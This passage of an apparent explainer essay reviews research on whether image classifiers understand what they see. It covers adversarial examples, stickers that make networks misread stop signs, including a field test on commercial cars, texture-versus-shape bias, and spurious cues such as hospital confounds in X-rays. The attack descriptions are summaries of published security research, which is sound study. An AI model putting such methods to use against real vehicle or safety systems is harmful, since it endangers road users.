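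mean of y × f(x) over examples (x, y) from P

is clearly above zero, which means that the feature tends to go up for one category and down for the other. It is a robust feature if the mean stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards both kinds. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

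Their main experiment tests whether the tiny changes contain any such patterns. The researchers took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose another category, say "cat". They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the pictures in this set look mislabeled. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on the set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

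The new network learned something useful about real cats, which it should not have done if the changes were meaningless quirks of the first network. In one version of the experiment, where the researchers chose the new categories at random, it got 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, the new network got 87.9%.

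In the other, stricter version of the test, every category had a fixed replacement, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible contents of these pictures would therefore call a real dog a cat. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet pictures. Almost the only thing in the training set from which it could have learned to recognise real cats was the faint pattern that had made the first network label a picture "cat".

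The stricter version mattered because the search can also add faint traces of robust features, as Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A simple classifier that used only robust features, trained on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, got 23.5% of the ordinary test pictures right, so part of the 63.3% may have come from such traces. Trained on the set with fixed replacements, the same classifier got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh judged the result from that set to be better supported. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions in 2026 and got 62.0% with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed replacements.

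Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, in which they sought to remove the fragile patterns from the training data. To replace each training picture, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal response matched its response to the original picture. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new pictures had some resistance to attack. This result has held up less well. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the network kept 42.2% accuracy at a limit of 3 but only 2.0% at a limit of 8, and they found that the new pictures still contained fragile patterns.

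The relabelling experiment matters more than the other for arguments about understanding. If it is right, the network in the ostrich case had learned a real pattern in photographs of ostriches that people can't see, and the search added that pattern to a picture of a bus. It also explains why errors carry over from one network to another, since different networks trained on similar photographs would find many of the same patterns. In a test of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also those the original attack fooled most often.

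### Quirks, whiskers and shortcuts

Some adversarial examples don't come from predictive patterns, although the phrase "not bugs" in the title suggests that they all do. Nakkiran (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed the search to look for pictures that one network would misclassify and ten similar networks would still get right. The resulting changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes from the standard search. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, the network trained on the relabelled pictures got only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right, because it had learned to match the visible contents to the wrong labels.

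Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contain no fragile patterns to learn. The pictures were either all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can tell the two kinds apart even after very large changes to the pictures. But a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels would change its answer for almost any test picture after a tiny perturbation. The same network was robust if training stopped early, so its fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

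Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs. Their claim was that useful fragile patterns exist, so fixing the bugs would not be enough. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, because the changes that did not carry over to other networks were the ones from which a new network learned nothing. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though it makes their claim more modest than the original paper's title.

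Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples use patterns in the data and how many use quirks of one network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average response to a picture before and after the attack. If the copies also respond as though the category had changed, the attack has probably used a pattern in the data, but if they hardly react, it has found a quirk of one network. With changes limited to 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network changed the copies' average response by less than a tenth of the usual difference between categories. At a limit of 8, only 0.2% did. Whether adversarial examples are mostly quirks or mostly predictive patterns therefore depends on how much the attacker may change the picture.

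The quirks were also unstable. After the sort of cropping, flipping, slight rotation and colour change used in training, about 86% of pictures made with Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label, while about 95% of those from the standard search kept the wrong one. One weakness of the measure is that copies with the same design and training data might share a quirk that isn't a pattern in the photographs. Crawford and colleagues accept that the measure may not suit every type of network, and that there is probably no sharp line between the two sorts.

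Even where the patterns are real, it's unclear how strange they are. Melanie Mitchell, whose 2018 essay used adversarial examples against deep learning, later co-wrote a paper on this question. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposed that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than to statistical accidents in the data that are unrelated to the animal. A slight change to the image can disturb such a detail without affecting the whole animal.

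To test this, they trained networks on relabelled pictures, so that only fragile features could help, and tested them on pictures designed to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network trained with fixed replacement labels should have done worse than guessing. On nine ImageNet categories, it scored between 21.8% and 25.4%, against about 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, most of its scores were only 1 to 4 points above the 10% expected from guessing. Crawford and colleagues later found that the procedure used to make the test pictures leaves fragile patterns behind, so the pictures may not have contained only robust features. Crawford and colleagues themselves take this problem as evidence that the two kinds of feature are hard to separate.

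Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the fragile patterns should be called useful at all. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. Li and colleagues also used three methods that learn from pictures without labels, and checked how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. With one of these methods, training on CIFAR-10 pictures containing only robust features preserved about 79% of the accuracy from ordinary pictures. Training on pictures containing only fragile features preserved about 43% with the same method and about 31% with the least favourable one. They conclude that the fragile patterns are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

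This is a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues set, and Li and colleagues took the patterns from a supervised network, so it isn't surprising that the patterns were less useful to networks trained by other methods. The systems that critics targeted in 2018 and 2019 were mostly supervised classifiers, and the original finding still applies to those. But it would be risky to assume that a model trained in another way relies on the same patterns, because Li and colleagues found that attacks designed for one way of training rarely worked on networks trained in another.

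### The striped "school bus"

The striped "school bus" on Marcus's list comes from Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune's 2014 paper *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of pictures and keeps those the network scores highest for the chosen label. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post, introduces the paper as its first case of adversarial examples. The evolutionary search is adversarial, but it doesn't start from a photograph or limit the size of the change.

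The altered photograph still shows a bus, so "ostrich" is plainly wrong. The stripes don't show any of the 1,000 objects on the network's list, so any label would have been wrong, as Lipton's reply implies, and the fair complaint about them is that the network was highly confident.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that fooling a network often doesn't require a lengthy search. They gave a network trained on handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of random noise. It assigned a probability above one half to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear classifier did the same for 59.8%. Another type of network, which gives a high score only to inputs close to examples it has stored, made no such mistakes. Networks of this type are poor at recognising varied pictures, however. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the regular designs in Nguyen and colleagues' pictures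 came from the search method and weren't needed to fool a network, except perhaps on ImageNet.

A person can see what the striped picture has in common with a school bus, but can't see the invisible change. The picture suggests that yellow and black stripes were enough for that network to classify it as a school bus, without any wheels or windows. That is closer to evidence of a shortcut, or of a bias toward surface pattern over shape, than to evidence of fragility. But it is only one picture, chosen by an optimiser, and it doesn't show whether the network would recognise a bus without stripes.

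### The turtle, the toaster patch and the stop sign

The physical objects on the critics' lists come from searches with different constraints. An invisible change to a digital picture may be lost in printing, and a camera can see an object from many angles. To make the turtle that a network labelled a rifle, Anish Athalye and colleagues simulated many views of it and searched for a surface pattern that would cause the error on average across those views. The sticker that made a network label a banana a "toaster" follows a similar principle, but the attacker changes one small area as much as necessary and leaves the rest of the scene alone. Because the sticker is easy to see, it shows that a conspicuous pattern can outweigh the main object in the picture, not that the network is sensitive to invisible changes.

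The stop sign influenced public discussion the most because of what it seemed to mean for self-driving cars. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers, meant to pass for graffiti, to make a network read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They searched for a pattern using photographs of signs from different distances and angles and simulated changes, kept it within chosen areas of the sign, and favoured colours a printer could reproduce.

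The network was small, with three convolutional layers, and was 91% accurate on its standard test. The researchers had trained it themselves to recognise 17 types of American road sign, and they had full access to its settings. With the best set of stickers, it labelled the sign a speed limit sign in all the photographs taken from 15 fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled as a car drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph. A different sticker design worked in 66.67% of the fixed positions. Against a second network, trained mainly on German signs, stickers of the first kind worked in 80% of the positions and 87.5% of the frames.

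In some of the errors, the network only narrowly favored the wrong label. From five feet away at a slight angle, it gave the speed limit a probability of 0.39 and the stop sign 0.30. But the result was repeatable. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) describes a new version of the attack on the same network. This version produced the intended wrong label 95.6% of the time and some wrong label every time.

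The main limitation is that the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the network. A car needs a detector, a program that finds and names the objects in a scene. When Eykholt and colleagues tried less careful, partly random crops, the attack's success rate on the first network fell to 70%. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports a more direct test, in which two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the stickered signs. The paper argues that detectors are harder to fool because they crop the image themselves, and not very precisely, so a pattern has to work for many crops as well as many distances and angles.

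The word "currently" in that title was justified, because *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) followed within months. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) found that the original kind of sticker was not enough, but that an extended version of the method could make a detector miss a stop sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled a detector, with patterns so obvious that a person would probably notice something odd. The same paper shows that the detector also misread real stop signs with graffiti, stickers or a foreign word on them, errors that involved no search, like the refrigerator caption.

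*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that a vandal could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. This makes the stop sign a weaker example of danger, but it doesn't change what the error reveals about the network.

None of these tests involved the system inside a car that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. The broadest test so far is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States and rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', this time to stop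 the car from noticing a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Because manufacturers keep their software secret, the researchers designed the stickers against publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

They tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and practice detector, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, attacks carried over between research models 51.6% of the time on average. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, and three attempts per combination are too few to detect an attack that works only occasionally.

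Wang and colleagues think memory may be one reason for the low rate. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute later. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there were ten such moments, and the attack had an independent 90% chance at each, it would succeed only about 35% of the time. But memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that the researchers fooled had it. The difference may lie in the recognition software, which outsiders can't inspect.

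The stickered stop sign is good evidence about two research networks that received neatly cropped pictures, and the method behind it also worked on at least one car on the market. These results don't support the idea that a few stickers will make cars in general misread stop signs.

### What the altered bus reveals about the network's rule

After the search, the photograph still showed the wheels, windows and yellow paint of a school bus. The new label proves that something else outweighed these features in the network's rule, but not that the rule ignored them. In the worked example, the visible bus could have contributed 5 to the score and the invisible pattern −10.5, so that both affected the score but the pattern had the larger effect. To find out whether a network uses the shape of a bus, a tester has to change the shape and see whether the score changes.

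Goodfellow and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion years before Marcus or Mitchell. They wrote that good test results do not imply that models "truly understand the tasks we have asked them to perform", and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with nothing behind them. The relabelling experiment counts against that comparison. A network that had learned almost nothing except fragile patterns could still name many new photographs correctly, so it had learned something useful, though not what a person would expect.

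This supports Mitchell's narrower claim that such programs don't process pictures "in any humanlike way", although later experiments suggest that the same changes can slightly influence people's guesses. It is much weaker evidence that a classifier can't apply the concept of a bus across varied situations, because rain, dirt and poor light don't change each of an image's 150,528 values according to the network's weights.

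## The cat with elephant skin: texture against shape

Researchers can test whether a network uses an object's shape by keeping the shape and replacing the surface. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People said it was a cat, but a standard ImageNet classifier labelled it an elephant.

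The usual account at the time was that convolutional networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects. But some results suggested that texture matters more than shape. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers scrambled the overall layout, but they did badly on sketches, which keep the outlines and lose the texture. To settle the question, researchers needed pictures in which shape and texture conflict.

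### Building the composite pictures

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly.

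They combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that gives one image the look of another. To make the cat with elephant skin, a program adjusts a new image until a network's internal responses match both the layout of the cat photograph and the overall statistics of the elephant skin, regardless of where each detail of the skin occurs. Pairing 16 shapes with 16 textures gives 256 combinations, and they made five pictures of each, for a total of 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and the texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 in which they conflicted.

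The study had 97 participants spread over nine experiments, and ten of them did this one. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short any further processing in the brain. Participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

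and left out any answer that matched neither cue. People's shape bias was 95.9%. The networks' scores were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, all of them classifiers trained on ImageNet. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's three most probable labels were Indian elephant, indri (a lemur) and black swan. Together they took 99.9% of the probability, so the cat's outline had almost no effect on the answer.

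The researchers made a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet, to test whether the network's design caused the texture bias. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The researchers used different style-transfer programs for the training and test pictures, which makes it less likely that the network had merely got used to one program's quirks.

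The new network also did fairly well on ordinary photographs, where the right label was among its five best guesses 82.6% of the time. The standard network, which was trained on ordinary photographs, scored 92.9% on them but only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. The same design can therefore learn to rely on shape if the training data require it. Later experiments complicated the question of whether this also makes a network more robust.

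### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that ImageNet doesn't require shape, by building networks that could not use it. They modified ResNet-50 so that it examined a picture 224 pixels wide only through small square patches. The resulting network, which they called a BagNet, calculates how strongly each patch supports each of the 1,000 categories, averages this support over all the patches, and chooses the category with the highest average. A patch's position doesn't affect the average, so a BagNet can't take into account that an elephant's trunk is attached to its head.

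With patches 33 pixels wide, the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of the test photographs. With 17-pixel patches it was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's result. Geirhos and colleagues then trained and tested BagNets on their repainted pictures. The accuracy of a network with 9-pixel patches fell from 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet to 10.0% on these, so the repainting had removed most of the information that small patches carry.

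A BagNet shows what is possible on ImageNet, but an ordinary network might reach its answers differently. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 behaves much like a BagNet. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled photographs into texture-like images that people found very hard to recognise. They also covered parts of a picture, one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering several well-separated parts together is exactly the sum of the effects of covering each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks. The scrambling method doesn't work on ResNets, for reasons researchers did not fully understand, so the evidence is weaker for the network that labelled the cat an elephant.

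### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The shape-bias score is a ratio, and a ratio can hide how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give a simple example. Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, and another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Their scores are

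8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80% and 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

although the first network fails on nine pictures out of ten and the second on none.

The score can also rise when a network has hardly improved at recognising shapes. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports an example. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs named the shape in 13.5% of the composites and the texture in 48.2%, a shape bias of 21.9%. Another, which had learned most of its settings by working out how far each photograph had been rotated, named the shape in 14.2% and the texture in 29.8%, a shape bias of 32.3%. Almost all of the ten-point increase came from recognising fewer textures.

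The list of permitted answers also affects the result. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test limited to 16 categories that don't include rabbit counts the answer as "cat". Kim and colleagues report that when they restricted the answers, a set of ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 20% of composites and the texture in 30%. When they allowed any ImageNet category, these figures fell to 4% and 21%. On these averages, shape's share of the matching answers drops from 40% to 16%, so removing the restriction makes the preference for texture look stronger, even though the networks named both shape and texture less often.

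### Crops, colours and blur

To find out where the bias came from, Hermann and colleagues first checked whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, a kind of figure that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training for the large letter.

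They then tested the effect of cropping the training photographs. Engineers usually train networks on a random crop of each photograph, sometimes covering as little as 8% of it. A crop that small might show part of an elephant's side and none of its outline. When the researchers always cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50.

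Larger crops, distorted colours, blur, added noise and longer training raised the score for ResNet-50 to 62.2%. The proportion of composites that the network classified by shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the higher score was not an artefact of the ratio. However, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The changes helped with sketches, but many ImageNet categories are dog breeds with similar outlines, and a network may well need the coat to tell them apart.

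The network's design mattered less. For instance, replacing convolution with attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give each nearby location, left the shape bias at about 20%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the difference between people and these networks may come mainly from what each has seen. People see objects in dim light, in haze and from far away, while most photographs in the standard collections show them well lit.

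The same study found that a network can contain information about shape that its answers don't reflect. The researchers left a trained ResNet-50 unchanged and trained a simple classifier to name the shape in a composite from the network's internal responses. The classifier was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for texture and 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%. The last stages of these networks lost part of the shape information.

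### Taking away one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the 2018 conclusion. They argue that the composites push networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer carries over colour and small pieces of outline with the texture, and it spreads the texture across both the object and the background. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes.

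A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is consistent with the objection about the background. They filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white, instead of using style transfer. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, but the pictures also differed in other ways, such as having no contours inside the object.

Burgert and colleagues also object that when cues conflict, one can determine a network's answer because it stands out, even if the network depends on it very little in ordinary pictures. So they removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the tiles, smoothed texture with a filter that kept the main edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from a list of category names. The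 table shows how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept. ViT and CLIP are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text.

| | Tiles shuffled, 3 × 3 | Tiles shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
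| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed but only 28% when the smallest tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and that the 2018 result may have reflected this. Modern training removes much of the weakness without changing the design, which supports Hermann and colleagues' view that training matters more than architecture.

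However, the tests behind the 80% and 28% figures didn't remove equal amounts of texture and shape. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, and the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have done more damage. The researchers acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

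The result also doesn't rule out the strategy that BagNets use. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the smallest tiles is about 37 pixels across, so a cut would run through most of the 33-pixel patches that a BagNet looks at. One would expect a network that relies on small patches to perform poorly on such pictures, whether it looks for fur or for the curve of an ear.

### Composites that people can't read

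Kim and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the 2018 pictures. When they asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the composites, the participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. In one composite, the elephant texture hides the keyboard that supplied the shape. In others, the supposed texture still contains recognisable outlines.

People's shape bias of 95.9% might therefore reflect both a real preference for shape and difficulty recognising the textures. In another of the 2018 experiments, ten people were told to ignore the shape and report the texture, and their shape bias was still about 70%. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape is hard to ignore, but some of the textures may have been unrecognisable.

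Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 20 categories. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry and the cheetah. Each test picture shows either white outlines on a black background or shuffled patches from inside the object. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Each network gets separate scores for shape and texture. A picture adds 1 to the score if the right label ranks first in the network's output among all the ImageNet categories, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. Texture accounts for 49% of a standard ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 77% on the original composites.

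These two percentages measure different things. The cues never appear together in the new test, so the score reflects how well a network can use each cue alone. A network might recognise outlines well and still rely on texture when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also chose categories whose cues both networks and people could recognise, which makes the test clearer but less representative of ImageNet.

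The critics don't agree with one another either. Kim and colleagues report that Burgert and colleagues' test shows no shift towards shape, even in networks whose training was meant to produce one. That counts against the test only if the training did make the networks rely more on shape.

The evidence still supports a narrower version of the 2018 claim. When texture and shape conflict in these composites, CNNs trained on ImageNet in the usual way give the texture's label far more often than people do. Hermann and colleagues got the same result with networks they trained themselves, and the BagNets show why ImageNet training allows it. The evidence no longer supports the broader claims that such networks depend mainly on texture in ordinary photographs, or that convolution makes the bias unavoidable. It may be more accurate to say that the older networks relied on local detail at the expense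 of the overall arrangement, since a small patch can contain part of a contour as well as part of a surface.

### Later models and the effect of a prompt

Larger models came closer to human results on the original test. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report that their model matched people's balance of shape and texture better than any earlier model.

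Vision-language models, which can discuss pictures in words, have intermediate scores. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues showed a range of these models the 2018 composites and asked "Which option best describes the image?", followed by a list of the 16 categories. Of the 19 models that gave usable answers, 18 chose shape more often than texture. The scores ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision at 64.1%.

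Many of these systems process images with a version of CLIP, which on its own has a shape bias of about 60%. Connecting a vision component to a language model changed the shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 points, so the language model has some influence on whether the system relies on shape or texture. The models also put nearly all of their confidence in one answer. When LLaVA-NeXT 7B chose one of the two cues, its second choice was usually an unrelated category rather than the other cue.

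Gavrikov and colleagues then tried to change the bias by rewording the question. They asked the models to identify the primary shape or the primary texture, and had a language model search for prompts that would push the bias further. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question and between 49% and 72% with the other prompts, while its accuracy hardly changed. At 49%, its answers that matched either the shape or the texture were split about evenly between the two. Prompts were better at moving the models towards texture than towards shape. The search used the same composites as the final test, so the range might be narrower on new pictures. The researchers point out that people were also hard to steer, since those told to report texture still had a 70% shape bias.

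These models date from 2023 and early 2024. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, on seven other conflicts but not on shape against texture. The closest of the seven combines the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail from another. People went by the coarse pattern 79.5% of the time, and four of the models did so 42.1% to 60.4% of the time. At least on this test, then, the gap between people and models had not closed by late 2026.

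How well prompting worked in the 2026 study depended heavily on the cue. When a word lay across a picture of something else, Gemma-4-12B followed the word 6.6% of the time under a neutral prompt and 98.7% of the time when told to. With the coarse pattern, a targeted prompt raised its score only from 44.1% to 56.5%. The researchers found that several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the vision component's output, so the language model had little to select from. They shifted the balance much further by training a few extra inputs for the vision component. With these, the models followed the chosen cue 87% to 99% of the time in the coarse-against-fine conflict and in another between foreground and background.

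### Elephant skin belongs to elephants

Brendel and Bethge's networks often recognised a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. In the terms used earlier, the fingers are a spurious cue, since they aren't part of the fish and aren't there when it is in a river. The texture of elephant skin is a core feature, because it belongs to the animal and, outside a laboratory, almost anything covered in it is an elephant.

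An image of a cat with elephant skin contains real evidence for both "cat" and "elephant", so "elephant" is not a plain mistake, as "ostrich" was for the altered school bus. The 2018 instructions told people that there was no single right answer. For some tasks, texture is even the better guide. Strawberries and honeycomb, for example, have more distinctive surfaces than outlines. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images performed much worse when the texture was smoothed, as one might expect when the categories include fields and residential areas.

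A low shape bias doesn't show that a network lacks the concept of a cat. A classifier might give a label five points if the shape fits and six if the texture fits. It would call every cat with elephant skin an elephant, so its shape bias would be 0%. Yet it would still recognise a drawing of a cat, because "cat" would get five points and every other label would get none. A classifier that ignored shape completely would also score 0%, but it would not recognise the drawing. The composite images therefore can't show whether a classifier weights the evidence unusually or ignores shape completely.

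Pictures with the texture removed can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues found that standard CNNs were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes, and worse still with line drawings. These pictures do have right answers, but the researchers were cautious about them because they look so unlike the training photographs that the change in appearance, rather than a reliance on texture, might have caused the errors. That caution is relevant to why the networks failed, but if understanding means being able to apply a concept across varied situations, a network that can't recognise a cat in a drawing falls short whatever the reason.

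Even so, this shows a limit on the concept rather than its absence. ResNet-50 could name cats in thousands of new photographs, and a simple classifier could recover much of the shape information from its internal responses. The case for a missing concept is much stronger for a BagNet. As Brendel and Bethge note, five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would, because its rule doesn't represent how the parts fit together. VGG-16 comes close to that. For ResNet-50 and later models, the composites are better evidence that a network weighs real features differently from people. This supports Mitchell's phrase about programs that don't understand "in any humanlike way", but not the stronger claim that they have no grasp of what a cat is.

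## The cow on the beach and the hospital marker: cues that merely accompany the answer

The grass around a cow, unlike an elephant's skin, is a spurious cue, and a network that relies on it will probably fail when the cow appears somewhere else. The usual illustration comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows how a commercial tagging service, Clarifai, labelled three photographs. For cows in an alpine pasture, it gave the label "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow by the sea, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, also taken on a beach, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

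Three photographs can't show how often such errors happen, but this error has two advantages as evidence over the school bus misclassified as an ostrich. Nobody had to search for it, because cows do go to beaches. It also suggests a particular rule, which a tester can check by keeping the animal and changing the scene. A good test of a spurious cue can show which rule a network uses in conditions that nobody arranged to defeat it, though the well-known studies differ in how close they come to this.

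### Animals at new sites

The main experiment in Beery and colleagues' paper used camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or movement. The cameras are fixed, so the background at each site hardly changes. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 categories of animal. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites.

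The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at familiar sites and 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. More pictures from the same ten sites would not have helped much. In a version of the test with pictures cropped around the animal, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures and 83.4% with all of them.

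The cropped images also make it harder to blame backgrounds for most of the extra errors at new sites. Cropping more than halved the error rate at both kinds of site, but it was still 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. If the scenery had caused most of the extra errors, cropping it away should have closed most of the gap. The cropped images still included some of the ground behind the animal, and the sites also differed in lighting and type of camera. In one failure, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon.

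The experiment is therefore good evidence of a natural distribution shift, but it doesn't show which rule failed. Beery and colleagues nevertheless concluded that current systems were "glorified pattern-matching machines, rather than intelligent visual learners". Their own detectors, which had to find the animals in the picture, did better, scoring about 77% at familiar sites and about 71% at new ones on a standard measure of precision.

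### X-rays that gave away the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network could perform using a single cue. They trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The difference arose partly because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward, and partly because the labelling there was more liberal.

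The researchers scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Now imagine a program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH, so the program puts 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73 of such pairs in the right order. In another quarter of the pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the program gets half of those right by chance:

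0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

When Zech and colleagues tried this on their test data, the result was 0.861.

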